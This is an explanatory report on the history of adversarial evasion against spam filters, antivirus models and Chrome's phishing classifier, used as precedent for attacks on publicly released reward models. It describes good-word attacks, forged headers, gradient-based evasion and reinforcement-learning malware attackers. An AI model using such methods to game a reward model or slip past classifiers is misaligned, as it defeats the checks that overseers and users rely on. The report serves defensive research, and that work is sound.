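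Both filters were also stricter than most people would accept, since Lowd and Meek let them block 10% of the mail labeled legitimate (some of it mislabeled). The attacks worked better in a brief test at 5%, so a filter with a realistic setting would probably have been easier to beat than these figures suggest.

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Someone who has the filter's weights can skip the test messages and sort the words by weight.

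### Retraining and the next move

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible paragraphs. A filter could also give wrong verdicts at random, but a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. Lowd and Meek concluded that frequent retraining was "the only remedy we know of".

With a list of 1,000 good words found by the longer attack, a spammer could make naive Bayes block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. Both filters were then retrained on 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and those messages were copied to give them more influence. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and sometimes slightly more.

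In this test, however, the spammer couldn't search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already tried to calculate the moves on both sides. In their game, the spammer pays a cost for each change to a message and earns a fixed amount if it gets through. The spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap to the cut-off:

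$$\min \sum_j c_j \delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j g_j \delta_j \ge \text{gap}, \qquad \delta_j \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of change $j$, $g_j$ is how far it lowers the score, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if the spammer makes the change. In the earlier example, the gap is 3.8. If each added word lowers the score by 0.8 and costs 1, the minimum cost is 5, and the spammer makes the changes only if delivery is worth more than that. In the experiments, delivery was worth 20, so a spammer could add up to 20 words.

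The filter's best reply is to work backwards. For each message $x'$ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages $x$ that a spammer following this strategy, $A$, would have turned into it:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A message that scores just under the spam cut-off and contains several words strongly associated with legitimate mail now looks suspicious, because a spammer who disguised spam with the least effort would produce a message like that.

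Dalvi and colleagues tested ordinary naive Bayes and a filter that anticipated the spammer's changes on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spams when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The other filter missed 93 of the spams with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, that filter missed 164 spams and naive Bayes missed 408.

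The recovery is impressive, but the filter was given the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached a stable state. Spammers used the words that best signaled legitimate mail, and the next filter stopped counting those words in a message's favor. When spammers then dropped the words, they became signs of legitimate mail again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

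### Tricks in real mail

These papers don't show that spammers ran such algorithms. Lowd and Meek describe adding innocent words as one of the most common techniques in real spam, but the evidence from the time suggests that spammers relied mostly on guesswork. Wittel and Wu observed that spammers generally attacked the step where the filter splits a message into words, before the statistical analysis.

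Obfuscation was the most familiar trick. Spammers wrote "vi@gra", put spaces inside words, swapped letters for similar-looking ones, or encoded the text so that a mail program would decode it but a simple filter wouldn't. Each of these removes the original word's weight from the sum, because the filter has no record of the altered word.

Other tricks used the formatting language HTML to make a filter process different text from what the reader saw. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes spammers' particular interest in using HTML to hide words such as "Viagra" from filters. For example, a spammer could break up a word with invisible tags, and the reader's mail program would still display it whole. Spammers could also add innocent text that the filter counted but the reader never saw.

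These tricks had a common weakness, which Wittel and Wu regarded as the filters' main advantage: most of what they produce appears only in spam. A friend might conceivably write about Viagra, but hardly about "vi@gra". Once a filter has learned the new spelling, it is a stronger sign of spam than the old one, and the spammer needs another. (Good words are harder to learn against, because legitimate mail goes on using them.)

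### An open filter and its public weights

SpamAssassin, a free filter with public source code, gave spammers more information because the project published its rules and their default scores. The filter runs many hand-written rules on each message, and every rule that matches adds or subtracts points. According to the score file, the default cut-off is 5.0 points, and the scores are weighted so that the filter blocks about one legitimate message in 2,500.

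Some SpamAssassin rules subtracted points for signs of legitimate mail. In version 2.50, released in early 2003, a header from the mail program Mutt or a digital signature could subtract more than six points. An automatic search had chosen these scores to separate a collection of spam from a collection of good mail, and the signs were reliable there. But the people who sent that spam had never seen the new scores, and spammers who had seen them could easily forge a header. A spam scoring 10 points would pass with a score of 3.6 if it added a forged header that subtracted 6.4.

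*Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003), a public SpamAssassin bug report, records the project's discussion of the problem. The person who opened it in March warned that a single rule could become an "easy whitelist tool for spammers". Users then attached real spam with forged headers, and one administrator reported spam whose total score was below zero. In May, Lindquist (2003) told a mailing list in *Negative scores* that a few spammers were faking the headers of several mail programs in the same message.

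That last detail is the best evidence that spammers were working from SpamAssassin's rules. A spammer might forge one program's header to make a message look ordinary to any filter. But no genuine message comes from several programs at once, so forging several headers makes sense mainly against a filter that credits each one separately.

The developers lowered the credits in version 2.54. This reduced the share of spam caught in one developer's mail from 87.7% to 86.7%, but among 158 difficult spams that the filter had missed in another developer's mail, the number with negative scores fell from 13 to none. For version 2.60, they removed nearly every rule that a sender could trigger by forgery. One developer wrote that "nice tests are pretty much impossible as long as we are so popular".

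Findlay (2003), a SpamAssassin developer, wrote on a Debian mailing list that the only negative rules left would be the Bayesian ones and two schemes that vouched for senders. One of these schemes, from a company called Habeas, relied on legal rather than technical protection. *Check this X-header out* (Skoll, 2004) explains that Habeas owned the copyright in a haiku, licensed it to senders of legitimate bulk mail, and promised to sue anyone else who used it. SpamAssassin subtracted eight points from a message's spam score if it contained the haiku.

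Spammers copied the haiku anyway. The Register's *beware the habeas joe job* (2004) reported a wave of pharmacy spam containing it that January, apparently sent through hijacked home computers. The blog post *Spamassassin* describes a Viagra advertisement that set off several rules, including a Bayesian one worth 5.4 points. The advertisement would have scored 8.9 without the haiku, but scored 0.9 with it. Skoll set the haiku rule's value to zero on his own system.

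### Testing messages before sending them

By 2007, at least one major spam service had built SpamAssassin into its product. In *Inside the "Ron Paul" Spam Botnet*, Stewart (2007) traced a burst of spam promoting a US presidential candidate to Reactor Mailer, a system that rented out a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). His team at the security company SecureWorks obtained the software from a control server and ran it on a test machine. The software's web interface let customers check a message's SpamAssassin score before sending it.

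Stern (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, reported an estimate by the security company IronPort that the system sent 60% of the world's spam at its peak, or as many as 80 billion messages a day.

A rival botnet, Cutwail, did much the same. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, got access to 16 of its servers in August 2010, after persuading hosting companies to shut many of them down. Each control server ran a copy of SpamAssassin that automatically checked customers' message templates, and customers could keep adjusting a template until it passed. By one estimate, Cutwail sent 46.5% of all spam at its peak in May 2009.

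Operators of two of the largest spam systems privately tested their messages against an open filter. This is the closest parallel to an attacker who downloads a reward model and queries it as often as they like, although the spammers seem to have edited their templates by hand rather than used a search algorithm.

A message that passed the test copy could still be blocked. The published rules were the same everywhere, but recipients could change the scores, and the Bayesian part of each installation learned from its own mail. Many providers used other filters. Spammers therefore relied on messages that passed the test copy also passing filters that only partly resembled it.

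Cutwail's records can't show how much the check helped. They list 517 billion messages accepted by mail servers out of 1.7 trillion attempts, about 30%, but many filters act after acceptance, so an accepted message may not have reached an inbox. Most of the recorded failures also had nothing to do with wording. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the errors, and blacklists of sending computers caused another 16.9%. Three-quarters of the bots appeared on at least one blacklist within six hours of coming online.

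Spammers seem to have probed closed filters too. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet and found a template that was sent to only four addresses, all at large email providers (*On the Spam Campaign Trail*, 2008). A modified version went to the same four addresses a few hours later. The researchers suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the operator was testing whether new messages would get past the providers' filters. If they were right, the operator needed only a few ordinary accounts, but each test took hours and gave the provider a chance to notice. The researchers pointed out that a provider could look for this pattern.

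Storm also varied its messages automatically. Its templates contained commands that filled in random names, numbers and strings, so no two messages were quite alike. One command inserted hidden text, but the researchers found it only by experimenting with the software and never saw it in a live campaign.

*The Tricks of the Trade* (Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues, 2014) translates a Russian manual given to customers of the Cutwail botnet. The manual recommended messages that read like a friendly note from one person to another, suggested that HTML could help messages get past content filters, and advised customers to finish each mailing quickly, before filters had time to update. The researchers found much of the manual's mathematics to be wrong, but the advice about speed fits Lowd and Meek's results well. A message that passes a filter only has to work until the filter is retrained,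 and a botnet could send billions of copies in a day.

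## What happened when antivirus classifiers could be studied?

Antivirus programs and web browsers often check files and pages on the user's computer, so the classifier has to be there too. An attacker can install the software, find the model inside it and test changes to a file or page in private. Downloading a reward model gives an attacker much the same opportunity, except that an antivirus company may have encrypted or disguised parts of its model.

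### Cylance

In 2019, BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance sold an antivirus product built around a neural network. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered it. The firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a model that turned each program into 7,000 numbers and combined them into a score between −1000 (malicious) and 1000 (benign). Many of those numbers depended on pieces of text in the file, and text from a popular video game pushed the score strongly towards benign. The researchers suspected that Cylance had given the game special treatment because of false alarms about it.

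Adding text from the game to a malicious program made it look harmless without changing the program itself. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999. Ashkenazy and Zini described themselves as "not AI experts", and Ashkenazy said the analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

In their largest test, the best version of the attack got 88.54% of 384 malicious files past the model. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes warnings about software flaws, put the researchers' success rate at about 85%. Cylance reported a 50% success rate in its own tests. Different test files could explain the gap. The center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) points out that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

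Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the attack as a "universal bypass". In a statement reported in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company said the technique got around one component of its product "in certain circumstances". Cylance was right that the bypass was not universal, since even in Skylight's best result, 44 of the 384 files failed to get through. But its point that the technique got around only one component is less convincing, because Skylight had run altered malware on machines protected by Cylance and nothing stopped it.

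Skylight published on 18 July without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix. By 21 July Cylance had an automatic patch, which looked for signs of tampering, checked whether a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text Skylight had used, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on how easily others had fooled similar image-recognition networks, and did not report testing the patched product.

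Seven weeks later, Skylight Cyber said the attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was safe, a claim they couldn't check. None of these accounts reports criminals using the attack.

### The phishing filter inside Chrome

The closest precedent for a released reward model is the filter in Google's Chrome browser for phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of banks and other companies to steal passwords. In 2016, when Chrome had over a billion users, *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues) showed how much an outsider could learn from the copy of the filter on an ordinary computer.

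The filter added up weighted rules, much like the spam filters of the previous section. If $p$ is the filter's estimate that a page is phishing, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i \prod_j v_{ij}$$

Each $w_i$ is the weight of a rule, and each $v_{ij}$ is a number from 0 to 1 for a feature of the page, such as a word or part of its address. A rule could require up to four features together. Chrome blocked the page if $p$ was at least 0.5, which means the sum was at least zero.

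The researchers could read the weights directly while Chrome was running. Google had disguised the features by hashing them, which replaces each one with a code that can't be reversed, but anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the codes. Using large public text collections, the researchers identified 815 of the 1,009 features in about a dozen hours, enough to read 84.8% of the rules completely.

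They then collected 100 real phishing pages. All 100 got past Chrome when the team added features of legitimate pages, and all 100 also got past when the team removed signs of phishing instead. When the team added only words or phrases, the average page needed 3.7 of them. Adding six terms to a fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, or from about 6.6 to −1.0 on the formula's logarithmic scale.

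The need to keep a phishing page looking like the real one did little to prevent such attacks, because a web page can contain words that its visitors never see. Google's engineers had expected this need to make the attacks limited or difficult.

Liang and colleagues suggested deep learning as a defence, arguing that nobody could work out what the features inside a large network meant. Google later added a neural network that judges a small screenshot of each page. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, by Miao, Feng and colleagues, describes how several of the same researchers extracted that network too in 2023. Chrome stored the network in a compact form that didn't allow gradient calculations, so the researchers rebuilt it in one that did.

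The new attack got all 135 test pages past the image classifier, taking an average of 10.7 minutes per page without a graphics chip. To test whether people would notice the changes, the team showed altered and original pages to 23 computer science students. The students correctly identified altered areas on 34.0% of the altered pages, but they also reported alterations on 33.1% of the originals. The 2016 method still worked on the older filter, which Chrome had kept, although only 20 of the 135 pages needed it.

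Deep learning made the model harder to interpret, but gradients let an attacker fool it without understanding how it works. This result is the more relevant of the two for reward models, because they are also neural networks and their publishers release them in a form that supports computing gradients.

Miao and colleagues also retrained the network on 50 of their altered pages, and it then caught the other 85. But they did not attack the retrained network again, so the test has the same gap as Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters.

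### Altered malware still has to run

A reader can understand spam with a few misspellings, but changing an arbitrary byte of a program will probably break it. Malware authors therefore have less freedom than spammers, and much less than a policy in training, which can earn reward for gibberish.

They get around the constraint by adding material instead of changing what is there. A Windows program can contain sections that the computer never uses, but a classifier that reads the whole file still counts their contents. The Cylance attack exploited this mismatch between what the classifier reads and what the computer runs, which Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) call the semantic gap in *Against All Odds*.

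Much of the research on such attacks uses two published classifiers. MalConv is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. EMBER, published in 2018, is a collection of features from 1.1 million files, along with a decision-tree model. The features include each file's size, the outside functions it uses and statistics about its text.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) repeated an earlier white-box attack on MalConv with 1,000 malicious files. The attack used gradients to choose the contents of an unused section added to each file, and 95.4% of the files evaded detection. It failed on the other 4.6% only because MalConv was so confident about them that the computer rounded the score to exactly 1, which left no gradient to follow. A persistent attacker could easily fix that.

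Fleshman and colleagues also attacked a simpler model, which gave weights to short sequences of bytes. Adding the 41 sequences weighted most strongly as benign got every malicious file through. The same attack took only seven words against one spam filter and four against another. The team chose what to add by looking up the weights, whereas Lowd and Meek's attackers had to find good words by sending test messages.

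### Features that can only raise suspicion

If attackers mostly add material, a classifier could ignore every sign of innocence. Fleshman and colleagues did this by forbidding negative weights. In the simplest version, with a weight $w_i \ge 0$ for each feature $x_i$, the classifier flags a file when

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge |b|$$

where $|b|$ is a fixed amount of suspicion that training sets. Suppose this amount is 3 and a malicious file scores 4. In an ordinary classifier, three added features worth −0.5 each would bring the file down to 2.5 and let it through. If no weight can be below zero, nothing the attacker adds can bring the score below 4. The same reasoning works for a neural network whose final layer has only non-negative inputs and weights.

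| Classifier | Files or messages that evade it: ordinary | Non-negative | Accuracy without attack: ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The remaining 0.6% came from an oversight. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a padding symbol, which it had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware. Adding a section to the file replaced some of the padding and so made the file look slightly less like malware.

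The accuracy figures understate how much more malware the non-negative MalConv misses when nobody is attacking it. It missed 11.2%, while the ordinary version missed 2.8%. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because the ordinary version catches almost nothing under attack. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much of the malware a user meets has been altered in such an attack. They also suggest running both versions and relying on the non-negative one only when an attack seems to be under way.

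The guarantee covers only attackers who add material to a program. A malware author can still rewrite the program, or compress and disguise all of it, and Fleshman and colleagues left those cases out. The idea is also hard to apply to reward models, because a reward model that could only subtract points for faults would give its highest score to an empty answer.

### Three years of evasion contests

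Public contests tested these classifiers against people who could choose their own methods. The security company Endgame ran the first in August 2019 with two partners. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* announced that entrants would get the models' code and parameters, and would have to get 50 malicious programs past three classifiers while keeping the programs' original functions. The organizers ran each altered program on an isolated machine to check that it kept those functions.

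The three classifiers were MalConv, its non-negative version and a decision-tree model trained on EMBER's features. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Brazilian team got all 50 malicious programs past all three. The team put each one inside a new program with an ordinary structure, then added material from clean software.

Non-negative MalConv missed the altered malware and also flagged 87.72% of the 448 programs in a clean copy of Windows, while the decision-tree model flagged none. In the team's early experiments, adding large amounts of text also got malware past the non-negative model, which the theory seems to rule out. The padding problem may explain this. The contest version was trained on different data from the version Fleshman and colleagues tested, so the false alarms may reflect this particular model more than non-negative weights in general.

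Ceschin and colleagues noticed another bias, against files compressed with a popular tool that malware authors often use. Compressing files with it raised the decision-tree model's detection rate from 67% to 88%, although their contents were the same. In earlier research, the same tool had been one of the best ways to evade other classifiers. As with SpamBayes and CRM114, a change that fools one classifier can make another more likely to detect the attack.

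In 2020 the organizers, now the security company CUJO AI and Microsoft, let entrants submit defences as well. A defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware while flagging no more than 1% of clean files. Two defences qualified, and attackers faced both of them and the EMBER model. The attackers had a copy of EMBER, but the other two returned only a verdict of malicious or benign.

Quiring and colleagues submitted the winning defence, which combined several models and blocked a file if any one of them flagged it. One was a non-negative model of the kind described above, which was too inaccurate to use alone but useful as one check among several. Other parts checked for suspicious amounts of unused material and for series of queries that resembled an attempt to find a way past the defence.

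This made attacks harder but didn't stop them. The Brazilian team began by adding clean text and random bytes, as it had the year before. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) reports that this got 36 of the 50 programs past the EMBER model, 8 past the team's own defence and none past the winning one. After the team also disguised the malicious contents with simple, well-known encodings, all 50 got past all three.

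The team's own defence had previously caught 88.91% of 594 altered files from the 2019 contest, none of which it had seen in training. Later attacks still got past it. Quiring and colleagues also saw attackers test changes on their own copies of EMBER before sending the altered files to the hidden models, so a published classifier can help people attack unpublished ones.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that a software error let programs that crashed count as working malware during the contest's last five days. The apparent winner lost first place after the error was corrected, so requiring altered malware to still run makes a real difference to success rates. The organizer also submitted ten of the original programs to a large collection of commercial antivirus engines, which detected them 79% of the time on average.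 The engines detected the winning team's altered versions 62% of the time on average, although the same files had completely evaded the contest's three models.

In 2021, for the first time, no attacker got every malicious program past every classifier. The top attackers got between 25 and 32 programs past all the models, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). Six submitted defences had qualified, and the best let through less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 altered files. That percentage counts every failed attempt, but an attacker needs only one success per program. The Brazilian team won both as attackers and as defenders, and CUJO AI attributed part of the attackers' success to knowing their own defences.

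In a new event that year, entrants had to get phishing pages past a set of classifiers built for the contest. Four entrants succeeded with every page, and most entrants needed only five to eight queries for each success.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The contest teams worked out their changes by hand. Other researchers have trained attackers by reinforcement learning, with evasion as the reward. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, collect the success rates that developers of several such attackers reported:

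| Attacker | Against research classifiers | Against commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | 10% to 24% | Only average detections reported |
| AMG | 54% (EMBER), 11% (MalConv) | 2% |
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| MalwareTotal | 99% (EMBER) | 93% and 99% (two products) |

The rows come from different tests, so the attackers can't be ranked fairly from them. They do show that an attacker's success depends heavily on its target. AMG trained against EMBER, and that training was little use elsewhere. Against commercial products, the trained version evaded detection 2.31% of the time, compared with 11.65% for a version that chose its changes at random. Even against the target it trained on, gym-malware's evasion rate was only about two percentage points higher than that of random choices.

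MalwareTotal's results suggest that a trained attacker can beat commercial products. The other results in the table suggest that attacking a commercial product directly works better than practising on EMBER. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models were similarly specific to their targets.

Košťál and Jureček then ran AMG, MAB-Malware, MalwareTotal and two other tools, in six configurations, on two large collections of real malware. Some of the tools use reinforcement learning, and others use different kinds of search. For each malicious file, they kept the most successful altered version. EMBER had originally detected 18,750 files in the first collection and 25,204 in the second. After alteration, 98.4% of those in the first and 92.2% of those in the second got past it.

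These rates are upper estimates of what a real attacker would achieve, because they combine the best results of several tools and nobody checked whether the altered files still ran. All the tools are supposed to preserve a program's function, but one returned identical files for thousands of different inputs, and the researchers had to replace those files.

EMBER was also an easy target by 2026. It had detected only 42.1% of the first collection before anyone altered a file, probably in part because of its age. EMBER2024, a successor trained on newer files, detected 97.6%. The tools were much less successful against EMBER2024, and they couldn't consistently get past most of the ten leading antivirus products that the researchers checked. The tools trained on EMBER did particularly poorly against those products.

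In a final experiment, Košťál and Jureček added altered malware from the first collection, mislabelled as clean, to a classifier's training data until it made up 0.5% of the total. After retraining, the share of altered malware that got past the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A developer who retrains on attacks therefore has to be sure that the labels are right, particularly if outsiders can contribute examples.

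## How did evasion rates in spam and malware change over the years?

The evasion rate of spam is the share that gets past a filter. Nobody seems to have tracked this rate for ordinary users' mail over many years, so the long-term evidence comes from narrower studies. Most of them show that a filter misses more spam over time if nobody updates it, and that regular retraining usually prevents this. They disagree about how fast the evasion rate rises without updates.

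The main obstacle to measuring how spam evasion rates changed is a lack of data, because few people will let strangers read their mail. Fawcett knew of no personal email collections arranged over time when writing *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003). Several later studies used the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 at trap addresses meant to attract spam. The archive contains no legitimate mail, only spam sent to one person's addresses.

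Security companies see far more spam. The *Kaspersky Security Bulletin* (Kaspersky, 2006) reports analysing 300,000 to 500,000 messages a day from traps and samples of email traffic. Such figures describe what spammers sent rather than what got past filters, and they come from companies that sell filters.

After Kaspersky reported that spam's share of all email had fallen to a five-year low in 2012, Wang, Irani and Pu (2013) looked for signs that the spam business was dying. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* covers 5.1 million messages from the Spam Archive. The most popular topics kept changing, and the average message passed through almost eight computers on its way to the recipient in 2013, up from two in 1998. The paper concludes that spammers were becoming more sophisticated. This may be true, but the researchers didn't run a filter on any of the messages, so they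 couldn't tell whether more or less spam was getting through.

### Which tricks died out?

Each of SpamAssassin's hand-written tests checks for one sign of spam, so the tests can also serve as a record of spammers' tricks. Pu and Webb (2006) counted how often 495 SpamAssassin tests matched spam each month. They classed 236 as extinct, meaning that the trick had declined to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 matched tricks that persisted alongside the filters, and the remaining 195 fluctuated or showed mixed trends.

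In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of the tests as extinct and 31% as coexisting, compared with 48% and 13% in the original study.

Irwin and Friedman found that about half the tricks died out, but this figure is inflated because they also counted a test as extinct if it had been absent all along. They had to invent their own definitions because Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs, and the two studies used different versions of SpamAssassin. A trick can also disappear for reasons unrelated to filters, such as a change in spammers' mailing software, so its extinction doesn't necessarily mean that filters succeeded.

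*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) uses 2.2 million messages from the Spam Archive to compare how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin began detecting it. This comparison comes closer to showing cause and effect. The table gives some of the largest increases and decreases.

| Sign of spam | Rule added | Share of spam before | Share after |
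|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sender's greeting built from a numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Sender's greeting typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Most tricks declined after SpamAssassin began detecting them. Guerra and colleagues list ten that persisted, five of which concern the greeting that a sending computer gives to the mail server. These five probably persisted because someone who rents a botnet can't easily make thousands of hijacked home computers look like company mail servers, whereas a spammer can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals. But their increase may simply reflect the growth of botnets in those years.

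Hotmail's figures show that a spam trick is harder to stop when there are many ways to carry it out. Spam that encoded ordinary letters as HTML character codes fell from 5% of the total in 2003 to zero in 2004, soon after filters began detecting it. Legitimate mail rarely contains such codes, so the trick was easy to detect. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible tags rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word, and some were hard for filters to recognize.

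### Old filters on new spam

Guerra and colleagues also ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on the whole archive. They used only the content rules, because nobody could reconstruct the blacklists' earlier contents. The new rules in each release matched the most spam around the time it came out and less in later years, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge.

They then grouped the messages by which releases had caught them. The table shows the share of each group that each release caught. The bottom row is an average weighted by group size.

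| Kind of spam | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, probably undisguised | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Most common kind from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly sent before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All spam | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

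The rise from 30% to 87% overstates the filter's progress because the developers of the later releases had already seen most of this spam. The second row is more informative. This kind of spam became the most common in about 2004, yet the content rules released in June 2005 caught only 22% of it. The next main release caught all of it but came out only in January 2007. Real installations would have done better in the meantime because they also used blacklists and a Bayesian filter.

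Spammers kept sending this kind of spam despite detection. It made up almost half of the archive's new messages in 2010, when the two latest releases caught practically all of it. Some spammers may have been using old software, or they may have had enough recipients with weak filters to make a profit.

The last group in the table shows that updating a filter can make it worse at catching old spam. The 2007 release caught a third of this spam and the 2009 release caught none, after its developers had removed 253 rules. This kind of spam was rare by then, so the change did little harm, but there were signs that the spam was increasing again. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together, since spammers don't all change their methods at the same time.

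*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had not changed substantially over two years in which both the filter and spam had evolved. We would expect this result if both sides adapted at about the same pace. The evidence is weak, though, because the period was short and the institute publishes such projects without review.

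### How quickly does a frozen filter fall behind?

Lynam (2009), in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement*, measured this directly by running 49,086 messages that one person received over eight months through each filter in the order they arrived. One version of SpamAssassin used only fixed rules, while the learning filters received the correct label after each message. The table gives the share of spam that each filter missed, estimated from a trend line.

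| Filter | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, fixed rules only | 7.73% | 11.37% |
| SpamAssassin, rules and learning | 1.68% | 1.36% |
| SpamBayes | 5.91% | 5.82% |
| Bogofilter | 7.95% | 5.50% |
| SpamProbe | 1.29% | 0.81% |

The fixed rules missed about 50% more spam at the end of the period than at the start, which suggests that spam became harder to detect, at least for those rules. None of the learning filters got worse, but they had more and more mail to learn from, which would have helped them even if spam had stayed the same.

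The decline was less clear in a study by Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* ("ham" is legitimate mail). They trained a filter on one month of mail and tested it on later mail. They measured error as the chance that a random spam message would get a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. For one recipient, this rose from about 0.015% with recent training mail to 0.025% with training mail that was ten months older, a difference within the margin of error. For the other, the same person whose mail Lynam had used, it rose from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% after six or seven months. The filters were still very accurate even with the older training mail.

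At Hotmail, by contrast, techniques that worked well on years of historical mail could lose their advantage within a week of deployment. Spammers were trying to beat Hotmail's filter and could use their own accounts there to see which messages arrived, which probably explains the difference. Nobody was testing messages against a researcher's private filter, so it only had to cope with general changes in spam. SpamAssassin's fixed rules were public and spammers tested messages against them, which may be why the rules became less effective faster than the private filters did. No study compared a filter that spammers targeted with an otherwise identical one they couldn't access.

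Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) reported much larger losses in *A review of spam email detection*. They trained simple filters on five public mail collections from 2000 to 2010 and tested each filter on the other collections. The filters were more than 95% accurate on mail from their own collection, but the review's abstract reports error rates as high as 48.81% on other mail.

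That figure is weak evidence about ageing, because it comes from a filter trained on 2010 mail and tested on a collection from 2000, taken from a linguistics mailing list. A filter trained on the linguistics list misclassified 18% to 25% of later messages. Its error rate was about the same on mail from 2002 to 2006 as on mail from 2010, so the age of the training mail doesn't explain much. The source of the mail seems to matter more, since the filter trained on 2010 mail misclassified only 6% of SpamAssassin's 2002–2006 collection, which came from similar public sources.

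One of the filters, trained on mail from 2007, caught 86% of the Spam Archive's English messages from 2010 and 97% of those from 2018. It was probably treating nearly anything unfamiliar as spam, since it also wrongly flagged almost three-quarters of the legitimate mail in two of the other collections. The Spam Archive contains only spam, so a filter that does this scores well on it.

### The rise and decline of image spam

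Image spam is the clearest example of a trick that rose and then declined. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting the sales pitch in a picture and surrounding it with innocent or random text, which was all a text filter could read. Software for reading words in pictures existed, but it was too slow for a busy mail server.

Spammers first linked to pictures stored on the web, which kept their messages small. Many email providers blocked linked pictures, so spammers attached the pictures instead. The same picture went out in millions of messages, and filters began matching it against known spam. Spammers then made small random changes to each copy, or cut the picture into pieces that the reader's mail program put back together.

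Researchers had published several classifiers for spam images by 2008. The classifiers looked for properties that a spammer couldn't remove just by changing a few dots, and some also used the surrounding text. Later work found that combining text and image features was more effective than using either alone.

The figures that Jáñez-Martino and colleagues collected fit a rapid rise and decline in image spam. About 3% of the messages in a 2006 collection had an image attached, compared with 18% in one from April to July 2007 and 1% in one from 2010. But these collections came from different sources, and the percentages include legitimate mail. In the Spam Archive, Wang and colleagues never found images attached to more than 5% of spam. The 18% may therefore be partly due to the accounts on the server that received the 2007 messages, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

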